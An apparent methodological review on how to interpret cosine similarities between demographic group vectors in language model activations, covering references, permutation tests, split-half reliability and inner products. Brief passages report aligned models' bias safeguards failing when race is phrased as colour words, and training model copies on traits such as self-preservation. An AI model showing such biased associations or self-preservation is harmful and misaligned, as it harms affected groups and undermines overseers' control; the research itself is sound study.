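Many groups don't fall along a scale. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the vectors for such categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The paper's example is mammals, birds, reptiles and fish. The theorem behind the proposal assumes, roughly, that for any way of dividing probability among the categories, some text makes the model divide it that way.

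If k categories are at the corners of a regular simplex, the vectors from its centre to any two corners have a cosine of −1/(k − 1). The angle between them is 180° for two categories, 120° for three, about 109° for four and about 96° for ten. In this arrangement, mammals are no more opposed to birds than to fish, and all the cosines are negative simply because the categories are distinct. The theorem of Park and colleagues guarantees that the categories form a simplex, but not that it is regular, so some pairs can have positive cosines.

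Theory gives reasons to expect such an arrangement in a language model. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry (2026)* traces the idea to classifiers and describes later theory that extends it to language models by treating next-word prediction as a classification task in which several words can each have some probability of being right.

But finding a simplex is weak evidence, because almost any set of categories forms one in a space this large. Four points, for example, fail to form a tetrahedron only if they lie in one plane, which practically never happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, shows that random, nonsensical categories also form simplices, and that untrained vectors have the same geometry after the same rescaling. The vectors for nurses, Buddhists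 and Brazilians would also form a triangle, even though one person can belong to all three groups.

The distances between the corners can still be informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models, using the vectors in each model's table for predicting the next token and an adjusted measure of angles. The languages in each family formed a simplex-like figure, which is close to inevitable. But more closely related languages were also closer together, which did not have to happen. Abrahao recommends looking for this kind of departure from equal angles.

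Marinov and colleagues also found that the figure for the Germanic languages was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the family as a whole, as Park and colleagues predict for categories within a larger category. If religions follow the same pattern, the sign of the cosine between Hindus and Buddhists depends on the level at which the researcher compares them. Suppose each vector is the sum of a component for religion in general and a component of its own, and all these components are equally long and perpendicular to each other. The cosine is +0.5 when the vectors are measured from secular texts, because both religions involve temples, prayers and festivals. It is −0.33 when they are measured from the average of four religions, because only the differences between the religions remain. Neither value is evidence of hostility between Hindus and Buddhists.

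With three or more groups, comparing the cosines of all pairs can rule out the possibility that every pair is a pair of opposite poles. If one group's vector points opposite to two others, those two must point in the same direction. Three racial categories whose pairwise cosines are all −0.5 therefore can't be three pairs of opposites. They could be arranged like the corners of a triangle, or they could be unrelated groups whose vectors are measured from the average of the three.

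It is harder to tell whether a model represents women and men as a simplex or as an axis, because a simplex with two corners is a line segment. If the reference is the average of the two groups, the cosine is −1 however the model represents the groups. Sambandham and Schön used prompts without a gender as the reference, and their vectors for "male" and "female" had a positive cosine. In the published version of their paper, Park and colleagues give male and female as an example of a natural contrast, which they say many concepts lack.

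Texts about non-binary people could help distinguish the two accounts. Their average vector would lie between those for women and men if the model represents gender as a graded axis, and off the line connecting them if it represents a third category. A smooth spread of projections between the two ends wouldn't by itself show a graded axis, because it may reflect how certain the model is about someone's gender. For example, projections onto Cyberey and colleagues' gender vector closely followed the model's own probabilities for female and male words.

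### People who belong to both groups

One way to test whether a model represents two groups as exclusive is to look at how it represents someone who belongs to both. Aitken and colleagues trained networks on tasks with mutually exclusive labels and on tasks where labels could overlap. When each news article had exactly one of three topics, the internal states filled a triangle centred on the origin. Words such as "football" moved the state towards the corner for sport, and the state encoded only the evidence for each topic relative to the others.

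The result was different for admiration and approval, two emotions that can occur in the same text. The researchers balanced the data so that all four combinations of the two labels were equally common, and the networks tracked the labels separately. In a simplified artificial version of the task, the states formed a square, and the words for one label moved the state at right angles to the words for the other.

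The square shows how leaving out people who belong to both groups can create a negative cosine. Nurses and students provide an example, since nursing students are both:

- Neither: (−1, −1)
- Nurses who are not students: (1, −1)
- Students who are not nurses: (−1, 1)
- Nursing students: (1, 1)

Being a nurse changes only the first coordinate, and being a student changes only the second, so the model represents the two as independent. If a researcher uses the centre of the square as the reference and leaves out nursing students, the nurse and student vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a cosine of −1. If nursing students count towards both groups, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The cosine is also 0 if the reference is people who are neither nurses nor students, even when nursing students are left out.

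The effect is largest when all four combinations are equally common in the reference texts. If most of those texts are about people who are neither nurses nor students, the reference lies near (−1, −1) and the cosine stays close to 0. Studies of racial categories can have the same problem if their texts leave out people of mixed heritage.

Texts about people who belong to both groups also provide a direct measurement, which is their projection onto each group vector. Suppose the two group vectors have length one and cosine c. If membership in one group doesn't weaken the other, each projection should be about 1. If the model averages the two vectors, as a network with exclusive topics does when the evidence for them is equal, each projection is (1 + c)/2. This is 0 for exact opposites and 0.25 for two corners of a regular triangle.

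A researcher who finds a cosine of −0.5 between nurses and students could therefore compute the projections for nursing students. Projections near 1 would mean that the model represents them as fully nurses and fully students, despite the negative cosine. Religions are also worth testing this way, since many people in Japan take part in both Shinto and Buddhist rites. The prompts should describe one person with both identities, because a sentence about a nurse and a student describes two people and may give a different result.

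### Opposite words

Some group names are opposites in another sense. Vectors built from the words "black" and "white" could represent colours, especially if the texts don't make clear which sense is meant.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested how Llama 3 models interpret these words. In their word-association prompts, the model had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The researchers took the activations for "black" and "white" and inserted them into another prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much this raised the probability of each answer and subtracted the increase for "race" from the increase for "colour". A positive score means that the activations favoured colour:

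| Words in the association prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", meaning left open | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", with a cue for colour | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model, which was trained further to make its answers acceptable to people, represented the ambiguous words almost exactly as it represented colours, but it still represented race when the prompts used names. Sun and colleagues report that aligned models were 52.2% less likely than base models to interpret the words as race in ambiguous contexts.

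This also affected the larger 70-billion-parameter model's answers. With the ambiguous words, the aligned version linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons in 91.4% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the base version. With names, the aligned version's rate fell to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards respond to race, so they don't respond to what looks like a colour.

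A researcher who builds group vectors from these words should therefore check which meaning the vectors capture. One check is to build corresponding vectors from sentences about black and white paint. If the paint vectors have a high cosine with the group vectors, the colour meaning probably accounts for much of the result. Another check is to rebuild the group vectors with terms such as "African American" and "European American". These terms avoid the colour words but bring in geography and the shared word "American".

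A third group can also help distinguish these explanations. If the cosine between "black" and "white" is negative because the words name opposite colours, it should be much lower than the cosine of either with "Asian", which is not a colour word. If it is negative only because the categories are distinct, all three pairs should have similar cosines when the group means are equally far from their average.

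Words with opposite meanings can have a positive cosine. "Hot" and "cold" both concern temperature and appear in similar sentences, so their vectors have much in common. In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) examined 231 antonym pairs in the embedding matrices of 11 older models. The cosine was typically 0.65 to 0.75 when a clustering method put both words in the same cluster, and 0.40 to 0.50 when it didn't.

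Some of that similarity is anisotropy, since the average cosine between words was 0.42 in BERT-base, one of the models. But the values within the same group are well above this. "Hot" and "cold" can have a negative cosine only if subtracting the reference removes what they share, for example when the reference is the average of other words for temperature. Similarly, "black" and "white" might have a positive cosine when measured from sentences about the weather and a negative one when measured from the average of several colours.

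### Opposed traits with positive cosines

The reverse mistake is to conclude from a positive cosine that two things are not opposed. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model on examples of particular traits, such as self-preservation and caring about people. In one experiment, they compared 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained on a different trait. They computed each trait's vector as the average change from the original model's activations on 50 neutral prompts. The geometry works the same way for these trait vectors as for demographic group vectors, with the original model as the common reference.

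All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. Yet in a factor analysis, which groups traits by how they vary together, some of the traits were opposed in behaviour. Hunter and colleagues attribute the positive values mainly to a drift that all the trained copies shared, whatever their trait. This drift made up about 52% of each vector's length.

The size of the drift determines how much opposition it could hide. If every vector has length one, the drift contributes 0.52² = 0.27 to each cosine, and the remaining parts have a squared length of 0.73. If ρ is the cosine between two remaining parts, the full cosine is

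0.27 + 0.73ρ

The cosine is +0.27 for unrelated traits and −0.46 for exact opposites, and it is negative only if ρ is below about −0.37. A drift of this size would therefore hide mild opposition but not strong opposition. If the 52% refers to squared length instead, the formula becomes 0.52 + 0.48ρ, and even exact opposites would have a cosine of +0.04.

After Hunter and colleagues projected out the shared drift, the pairs that were opposed in behaviour were no more opposed in direction than random pairs (p = 0.68). Shared drift can therefore explain why the original cosines were all positive, but not why the opposition in behaviour was missing from the directions after the drift was removed.

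One possible reason is that neutral prompts don't bring out the differences between the traits. Another is that each vector comes from a single training run, so it may contain a lot of noise. The behavioural opposition may also have been weak, because the factor analysis counted some unlikely pairs as opposites, such as self-preservation and effort.

Training copies towards the high and low ends of the same trait would be a clearer test, since those should be the most likely to be opposites. Hunter and colleagues trained towards the low end for seven traits in their later behavioural experiments, but they compared activations in an earlier set of models. If the two ends of a trait also had a positive cosine after the drift was removed, this way of building vectors would be unsuitable for detecting opposition.

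For demographic groups, a positive cosine is equally inconclusive when a shared component is large, as in the earlier example with neutral texts.

### The inference from a negative cosine to opposites

To get from a negative cosine to the claim that a model treats two groups as opposites, a researcher needs something like this argument:

1. The vectors for the two groups have a negative cosine.
2. Unrelated groups would not have a cosine this low under the same construction and choice of texts.
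3. The vectors represent the groups, and not another meaning of the words that name them.
4. The negative value comes from what defines the groups, and not from another trait such as age.
5. The groups lie towards opposite ends of a scale, and are not just separate categories.
6. The model's answers depend on this difference in the way one would expect for opposites.

Therefore, the model treats the two groups as opposites.

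The cosine supplies only the first premise. In most of the cases above, at least one of the others fails or lacks support:

| Groups and reference | Premise that fails or lacks support |
|---|---|
| Women and men, measured from their average | 2, because any two groups would have a cosine of −1 |
| Three racial categories, measured from their average | 2, because centring forces at least two of the three cosines to be negative |
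| Nurses and students, leaving out nursing students | 2, because independent groups can have a cosine of −1 |
| "Black" and "white" in ambiguous texts | 3, because the vectors may represent colours |
| Pensioners and students, measured from the average adult | 4, because the negative value may come from age |
| Hindus and Buddhists, measured from the average of four religions | 2 and 5, because four distinct religions are enough to produce −0.33 |
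| Democrats and Republicans, measured from independents | 6, because the model may still give balanced answers |

Democrats and Republicans come closest to meeting the conditions of the argument. With independents as the reference, unrelated groups would have a cosine of about +0.5, so a clearly negative value would be surprising. Kim and colleagues' work also gives good reason to think models represent political positions on a scale. The researcher would still need to match the texts to rule out differences in other traits, such as age or religion.

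Even then, the premise about the model's answers needs separate evidence. Tam's chat model gave balanced answers although its activations distinguished the parties. Lu and Rimsky's results show the problem more directly. Their stereotype vectors had negative cosines with the refusal vector, but adding the stereotype vectors made the model refuse more often.

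## Checks for noise, shared data and the choice of inner product

The second of the six premises is the easiest to test, because a researcher can use the same texts to find out whether unrelated groups would have a cosine that low. It makes sense to run this test first, since a value that fails it isn't worth testing further.

### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test breaks the link between texts and groups without changing anything else. The researcher pools the texts about pensioners, students and nurses, reassigns the three labels at random, and repeats the whole calculation. The relabelled groups are all samples from one population, so their cosines reflect only chance and how the vectors are constructed. A few thousand repetitions give a null distribution, the range of values to expect if the groups don't differ.

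The shuffled cosines centre on the baselines for unrelated groups, not on zero. These baselines are about +1/2 for A − C and B − C, −1/2 for A − B and B − C, and −1/(k − 1) for k groups measured from their average. They apply here because each sample's mean is the population mean plus sampling noise, and the noise in separate samples has a similar length but no common direction. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues more generally that a similarity score cannot be interpreted without a baseline.

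*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) calculates a p-value from the shuffles as (r + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of shuffles and r is the number that scored at least as high as the real data. To test whether a cosine is surprisingly low, r instead counts the shuffles with a cosine at least as low as the real one. If 12 out of 999 shuffles meet that condition, p is 13/1,000 = 0.013.

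With matched sentences, the researcher should shuffle group labels only among versions of the same sentence. Shuffling across all the texts could give one group more sentences about loans than another, which never happens in the real comparison. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, shuffles labels within sets of six profiles that differ only in the group.

A permutation test also needs a statistic that can change when the labels are shuffled. One measure in *AgentFairBench* depends only on the highest and lowest score in each set. Shuffling labels within a set leaves those scores unchanged, so the p-value would be 1 whatever the data. The average cosine among k centred groups has nearly the same problem, because it stays close to −1/(k − 1) in every shuffle. Testing the cosines of individual pairs is better, as is testing the variation among them, which Abrahao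 recommends.

Shuffled cosines can be a misleading baseline when sample sizes are unequal. If the pensioner and student samples have 500 texts each and the reference has 5,000, the reference mean contains much less noise than the other two, and the shuffled cosines centre on 0.09 instead of 0.5. But real differences between groups don't shrink as the samples grow, so two groups that differ from the reference in unrelated ways could still have a cosine of about +0.5. A value of +0.3 would then be high compared with the shuffles but low compared with real unrelated groups. The researcher therefore also needs a comparison with groups or concepts that really differ but are unrelated to each other.

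Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, ran such a comparison in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The study concerns six "moral foundations" from psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each one, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear classifier to separate moral sentences from neutral ones and used its weights as a direction. Six unrelated concepts, including tense, topic and grammatical number, served as the control:

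| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated concepts | One pool for all six | 0.53 |
| Six moral foundations | Matched to each foundation | 0.26 |
| Six unrelated concepts | Matched to each concept | 0.01 |

The values for the unrelated concepts are very close to the baselines of +0.5 for a shared reference and 0 for separate ones. The 0.26 for the moral foundations is clearly above the second baseline, so the foundations do have something in common. A reader who compared it with the first would have reached the opposite conclusion. (The common part may be emotion and not morality. Reblitz-Richardson names this as a control that the study lacks.)

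### The width of the null distribution

The 1/√d rule for random vectors underestimates how much the cosine between two group vectors can vary by chance. For d = 4,096 it gives a standard deviation of 0.016, which makes a cosine of −0.4 look very large. The rule assumes that the two vectors are independent, which is false if they share a reference. It also assumes that every direction is equally likely, but activations vary much more along some directions than others.

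The effective dimension D measures how evenly the variation is spread. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal components, then

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

D equals d when all the variances are equal, and it falls quickly when they aren't. If one of 4,096 directions carries 14% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, D is only about 50. The typical size of a chance cosine is then 1/√50 = 0.14, so a cosine of −0.4 is less than three times that size in magnitude, compared with 25 times when all the variances are equal. Around a baseline c, the spread is about (1 − c²)/√D, which is 0.11 when D is 50 and c is +0.5 or −0.5.

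Shuffling the labels accounts for this, because the shuffled vectors come from the same activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) contrasts two controls. One is a random direction with the same covariance as the activations, which has the right effective dimension but omits the rest of the fitting procedure. The other is a direction fitted to shuffled labels with the full procedure. For group vectors, only the second would include the effect of a shared reference.

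Some kinds of shuffling would make the null narrow again. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles the coordinates separately within each experimental condition, which suits its test of whether differences between conditions are parallel. With group vectors, the same shuffle would misalign the high-variance coordinates of different groups, and the chance cosines would shrink towards 1/√d.

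A single random control is not enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares directions in the space of a model's parameters, where it derives the 1/√d rule for a direction that carries no information. One random direction had an average cosine of 0.0000029 with the gradients for a set of test items, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The gradients probably resemble each other, so they all share the same chance overlap with that direction. The same could happen to a researcher who compares 20 demographic groups with a single unrelated group, so it is better to use several unrelated groups.

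### Separate halves of the data

Independent noise in each group vector pulls the cosine towards zero, while noise that both vectors share can push it up or down. Suppose the true vectors for pensioners and students are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the noise in each sample mean has a squared length of 0.25. If both vectors use the same reference sample, its noise raises the cosine from 0 to 0.25/1.5 = +0.17. If the vectors are instead A − B and B − C, the noise in B's sample has opposite signs in the two vectors and lowers the cosine.

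Using separate data prevents this:

1. Split the texts for each group, and the reference texts, into two halves. Keep all versions of a sentence, or all texts by one author, in the same half.
2. Compute each group's vector in both halves. The cosine between the two vectors for the same group is its split-half cosine.
3. Compute the cosine between pensioners in the first half and students in the second, then the other way round, and average the two. This is the cross-half cosine.
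4. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.

Separate reference samples remove only the shared noise. If both halves of the reference are texts about nurses, the baseline cosine between unrelated groups is still +0.5.

The remaining noise makes the vectors longer without changing their dot product on average, which shrinks the cosine by a predictable amount. If r_A and r_B are the two split-half cosines,

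cross-half cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A × r_B)

If the cross-half cosine is −0.30 and the split-half cosines are 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected value to compare with the baseline is −0.30/√(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ −0.55. This is more than 1 below the baseline for two groups measured from a third, but close to the −0.5 expected for three centred groups.

The correction is unreliable when the split-half cosines are small. If they are 0.05 and 0.10, a cross-half cosine of −0.03 becomes −0.42, and a slightly different split could give a value below −1 or a positive one. The correction is also misleading if the halves share authors or sentence frames, because their agreement then includes shared noise. Nor does it strengthen the evidence, because it increases the uncertainty as well. If the uncertainty around −0.30 was ±0.20, it is at least ±0.37 around the corrected value of −0.55.

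The bootstrap, which resamples texts with replacement, is not a substitute for the split, because every bootstrap sample is drawn from the full set of texts. For a difference in means in a high-dimensional space, this overlap gives an average cosine of about 0.71 between the bootstrap directions and the direction from all the data, even if the vector is pure noise. Reblitz-Richardson treats a direction as stable if this average is above 0.8, or 0.7 in a later experiment. Those directions come from trained classifiers, for which the noise figure may be different, but 0.7 is probably too lenient.

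A comparison with separate data gave much lower agreement. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the six directions in a larger OLMo model from moral vignettes that other researchers wrote, five for each foundation. The cosines between the old and new directions were 0.07 to 0.21. All were positive, which is some evidence for the directions, but five texts per foundation are far too few for a precise comparison.

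### How many texts a vector needs

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how quickly a difference in means settles down. They had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. They then built vectors for the same concept from separate sets of stories and compared them:

| Stories on each side | Cosine between the two vectors |
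|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.994 to 0.995 |

These results agree well with the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how a split-half cosine r changes when each half becomes m times as large:

new cosine = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Going from 8 to 128 stories is an increase by a factor of m = 16, for which the formula turns 0.39 into 0.91 and 0.47 into 0.93. For 500 stories it gives about 0.98, a little below the measured values. A researcher can therefore use a small pilot to estimate how many texts to write. Groups that differ more subtly than honesty and deception would probably need more texts.

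With only 8 stories, the vectors already classified texts well, correctly ranking two new stories, one from each side, 81% to 93% of the time. So a vector that classifies texts well may still have a poorly determined direction, and classification accuracy can't replace a split-half cosine.

With m = 2, the formula also gives the reliability of a vector built from all the data. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which examines how irrelevant text in a prompt changes models' answers, uses the formula to interpret correlations near zero. On one benchmark, every model's corrected reliability was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Noise alone therefore couldn't explain the near-zero values. Similarly, if two group vectors each have a reliability of 0.75, a true cosine of −0.4 should appear as about −0.3, so a measured value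 near zero would be evidence against a true cosine of −0.4.

Split-half cosines also show how much of the difference between two vectors is due to noise. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two directions in a Qwen model, one for answering from facts presented as stored memories and one for answering from the same facts presented as ordinary context. Their cosine was 0.736, and the split-half limit was 0.942. Dividing 0.736 by 0.942 gives 0.78, so noise accounts for little of the gap between 0.736 and 1.

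If two vectors are exact opposites, their expected cosine is minus this limit, not −1. Even a strong reason to expect opposites can be wrong. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) told models how much worse it was to miss a case of diabetes than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. The two kinds of prompt should push decisions in opposite directions, so the researchers expected mirror-image representations. But a direction fitted on one kind of prompt didn't invert on the other. The models' answers also responded mostly to the size of the number in the prompt, whichever error it applied to, which suggests a shared component for large numbers.

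### Emotions that nearly coincide

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built vectors for four emotions in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Each vector is the average activation on recordings with that emotion minus the average on neutral recordings. The same ten people made all the recordings, so Kuli also built the vectors from separate halves of the speakers to check the effect of this shared data.

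Across the halves, the anger vector had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, and the happiness vector had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. If surprise's cosine with itself is about as high as the other two, the corrected cosine between anger and surprise is above 0.9. Without the split-half values, 0.60 might have looked like a moderate similarity. Sadness was clearly separate, since its cosine with its closest neighbour was 0.58 lower than its cosine with itself.

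The model's activations contained information that distinguished anger from happiness, even though the two vectors were similar. At the layer where Kuli compared the vectors, a classifier could tell the two emotions apart in new speakers 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The vectors were similar because subtracting neutral speech from both emotions left mostly what they had in common.

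The cosines between different emotions were about a third lower when the two vectors came from separate speakers than when both came from the same ten. Kuli attributes this drop to speaker identity, but part of it must come from noise, because a vector from five speakers is noisier than one from ten. With split-half cosines of about 0.62, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.77 for all ten speakers, so the extra noise alone would lower the cosines by about a fifth. The effect of shared speakers is therefore probably closer to a sixth than a third. Cosines between demographic groups could be inflated in the same way if the same authors or sentence frames appear in every group.

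Kuli then removed the direction that the four vectors had most in common, which changed the cosine between anger and happiness from +0.69 to −0.56. Most of this apparent opposition follows from the method. Kuli computed the shared direction from the same four vectors, so a weighted sum of the vectors left after the removal is exactly zero, much as with centring. Given how closely each original vector was aligned with the shared direction, the three cosines among anger, happiness and surprise must average about −0.44 after the removal. Only the small difference between −0.44 and −0.56 is specific to anger and happiness.

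The steering results also suggest that the shared direction was part of each emotion. When all of it was removed, the anger vector no longer made the speech sound angry. Removing half of it raised the average probability that a separate classifier gave to anger to 29%, from 18% with none removed.

### Stable vectors that fit few texts

A group vector with a split-half cosine near 1 may still describe few of the individual texts. For example, if the differences within matched pairs have an average cosine of only 0.05 with each other and each half averages 250 of them, the split-half cosine is 0.93, but a typical pair's difference is about 77 degrees away from the group vector.

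Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering worked better, and failed on fewer test questions, when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. They built vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested whether adding each vector made the matching answer more likely. Every way of writing the prompts had the intended effect on average, but the vector pushed the answer the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

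*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, concludes that a single direction is too simple for many of these behaviours. A single direction may also be too simple for a demographic group. If half the texts about pensioners concern poverty and half concern cruises, the average vector may represent neither topic well. Comparing random halves of the texts won't reveal this because both halves contain the same mixture, so the researcher should also split the texts by topic.

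Agreement among individual differences depends on how the texts are paired, although the group vector does not. If a researcher pairs a pensioner's sentence about a loan with a student's sentence about a train, the difference also reflects the change of topic, and agreement falls. Low agreement is therefore hard to interpret when the paired texts differ in more than the demographic group.

The wording of the prompts is another source of variation that random halves can't detect. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour with seven types of prompt, and the cosines between the results ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples with one type of prompt, by contrast, gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. (The samples came from sets of 1,000 examples, so some of that agreement may reflect examples that appeared in both.)

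Scherbakov and colleagues found much closer agreement, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 between vectors from five formats. Their formats differed only in the text before a story, and they always averaged activations over the story's tokens. Braun and colleagues also changed where they read the activations and whether the prompt instructed the model to show the behaviour. Averaging over the same kind of tokens in every text probably makes a group vector less sensitive to such changes.

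### The best layer and too few groups

A researcher who tries many layers and reports the most negative cosine will find low values by chance. Suppose unrelated groups have a baseline of zero and an effective dimension of 50. A single cosine would typically be within 0.14 of zero, but the lowest of 32 independent values would be around −0.3. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller. With 50 groups, the lowest cosine among the 1,225 pairs would be around −0.45 even at a single layer.

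To correct for selecting the lowest cosine from many, the researcher can repeat the search in every shuffle. If the reported cosine is the lowest across 32 layers and three types of prompt, the researcher should also take the lowest value from the same 96 combinations in each shuffle. The researcher can instead choose the layer using one half of the data and measure the cosine in the other half. The simplest option is to fix the layer in advance and also show the results for all the others.

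Reblitz-Richardson's work on moral dilemmas illustrates how much the choice of layer can matter. In each dilemma, two of six moral foundations conflict. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with the planes of foundations that weren't involved. The share was higher for the foundations involved, by 0.074 at each dilemma's best layer and by 0.052 averaged over all layers. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, so choosing the best layers didn't create the effect, but it did make the effect look about 40% larger.

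The same study shows that a test on a small number of groups can provide only limited evidence. Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one cluster and that loyalty, authority and sanctity form another. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing the average cosine within the predicted clusters with the average between them, then repeating the calculation for every other way to divide the six foundations into two sets of three. There are only ten ways to do this, since the order of the two sets doesn't matter, so even a perfect result would have had p = 0.10.

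The p-values in the 1B model ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across layers, so they do not support the predicted clusters. Reblitz-Richardson notes that they are also only weak evidence against the clusters, because the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

Writing more sentences would not help. They would make each cosine more precise, but the number of ways to divide the groups would stay the same:

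| Groups, divided into two equal clusters | Distinct divisions | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.008 |

A study of four racial categories therefore can't confirm a predicted pattern of two pairs in this way, however many texts it uses. It can still show that the cosine between two particular categories is too low to be sampling noise, because that test shuffles thousands of texts instead of four categories. Reblitz-Richardson compared 15 kinds of dilemma, which gave enough combinations to test a predicted pattern. Pairs that shared a foundation had an average cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for other pairs (p = 0.0001).

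### Changing the inner product

All of these checks use the ordinary dot product, which gives every coordinate the same weight. The dot product is one kind of inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Other inner products stretch some directions and shrink others, which can change the sign of the cosine. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −2) have a dot product of −1 and a cosine of −0.32. Halving the second coordinate of both gives (1, 0.5) and (1, −1), which have a dot product of +0.5 and a cosine of +0.32.

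Whitening is the most common way to choose the weights. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. The argument for it is that a difference of 1 means less along a direction where activations routinely differ by 10. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated and the second had twice the standard deviation of the first, whitening would produce this change of sign.

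Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) warn in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the weight cosine similarity gives each coordinate may be arbitrary. They study simple recommendation models, which predict what a user will like from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Doubling a coordinate for every user and halving it for every item leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the cosines between items. One common training method gives no reason to prefer either scaling, so the cosines can be almost meaningless. Queries and keys in a language model can be rescaled in the same way without changing their dot products.

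Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for a less arbitrary way to choose the inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female) in a text. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two such concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the vectors that the model uses to predict the next token, weighting directions by the inverse of the vectors' covariance across the vocabulary.

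For activations at the last layer, the matching rule uses the covariance itself instead of its inverse. Adding a group vector at this layer raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. Under this rule, the cosine between two group vectors is the correlation between their effects on the scores across the whole vocabulary. A negative value means that tokens one vector makes more likely tend to become less likely with the other. This interpretation doesn't carry over to the middle layers, where most researchers build group vectors, because later layers transform the activations before the model computes the scores. The correlation also gives rare and common tokens equal weight.

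The causal inner product is a reasonable tool for separating concepts, but a poor one for finding out whether two groups share associations. For example, being a nurse and being a pensioner are probably causally separable, since a person can be either, both or neither. If so, a true causal inner product would by definition make their directions perpendicular, whatever the model associates with the two groups.

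With 2,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, the activations don't vary at all in more than half of the directions, so the researcher has to add artificial variance to avoid dividing by zero when whitening them. Whitening also amplifies directions with little variance, which may contain mostly noise.

If the covariance includes the differences between groups, and these are much larger than the variation within groups, whitening pushes the centred groups towards equal angles. Four groups that formed two opposite pairs would end up evenly spread, with a cosine near −0.33 between any two. Using only the variation within groups avoids this distortion, which may also partly explain why the LessWrong critique found the same geometry in untrained vectors after rescaling.

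There is a good case for keeping the ordinary dot product in the residual stream. Many current models divide each activation by its ordinary length before passing it to a layer, so stretching one coordinate changes what the model computes, and adjusting the weights can't fully undo the change. This mostly removes the freedom to rescale coordinates that concerns Steck and colleagues. Steering also adds vectors in the model's own coordinates, where the ordinary cosine describes how far a step along one vector moves along another. The unrelated concepts in OLMo-2 had an average cosine of 0.01 without any rescaling, so at least in that model the ordinary dot product did not make them look related. The main weakness of the ordinary dot product is that a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the result.

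Changing the inner product doesn't remove the effects of the reference. The k centred vectors still sum to zero, so their average cosine remains −1/(k − 1) when they have equal lengths under the new one. The researcher therefore has to repeat the label shuffles with the new inner product.

A fair check on the choice of inner product is to pick one alternative in advance, such as whitening by the variation within groups, and report the cosine under both. If the signs differ, the negative cosine depends on how much weight the high-variance directions receive, and the researcher should find out what those directions represent before drawing any conclusion about the groups. Requiring the cosine to stay negative under every inner product would be too strict. If two vectors don't lie on the same line, a researcher can get any cosine between −1 and 1 by choosing the inner product, so the only negative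 value that would pass is −1.

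## Whether the geometry matches real group differences and predicts model behaviour

A negative cosine can pass every check for noise and still have no counterpart in how people differ or in what the model does. Three claims are easy to run together here, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Group identity can be read from the activations.** A classifier can tell whether a text concerns a pensioner or a student.
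- **The arrangement of the groups matches differences among people.** Groups that give more different answers in surveys also lie further apart in the model.
- **The model uses the arrangement.** Moving an activation from one group's position towards another's changes the answers accordingly.

The cosine between two group vectors describes how the vectors are arranged relative to each other, so it relates to the second claim, but people who interpret a negative value usually want to establish the third.

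### Reading identity from activations

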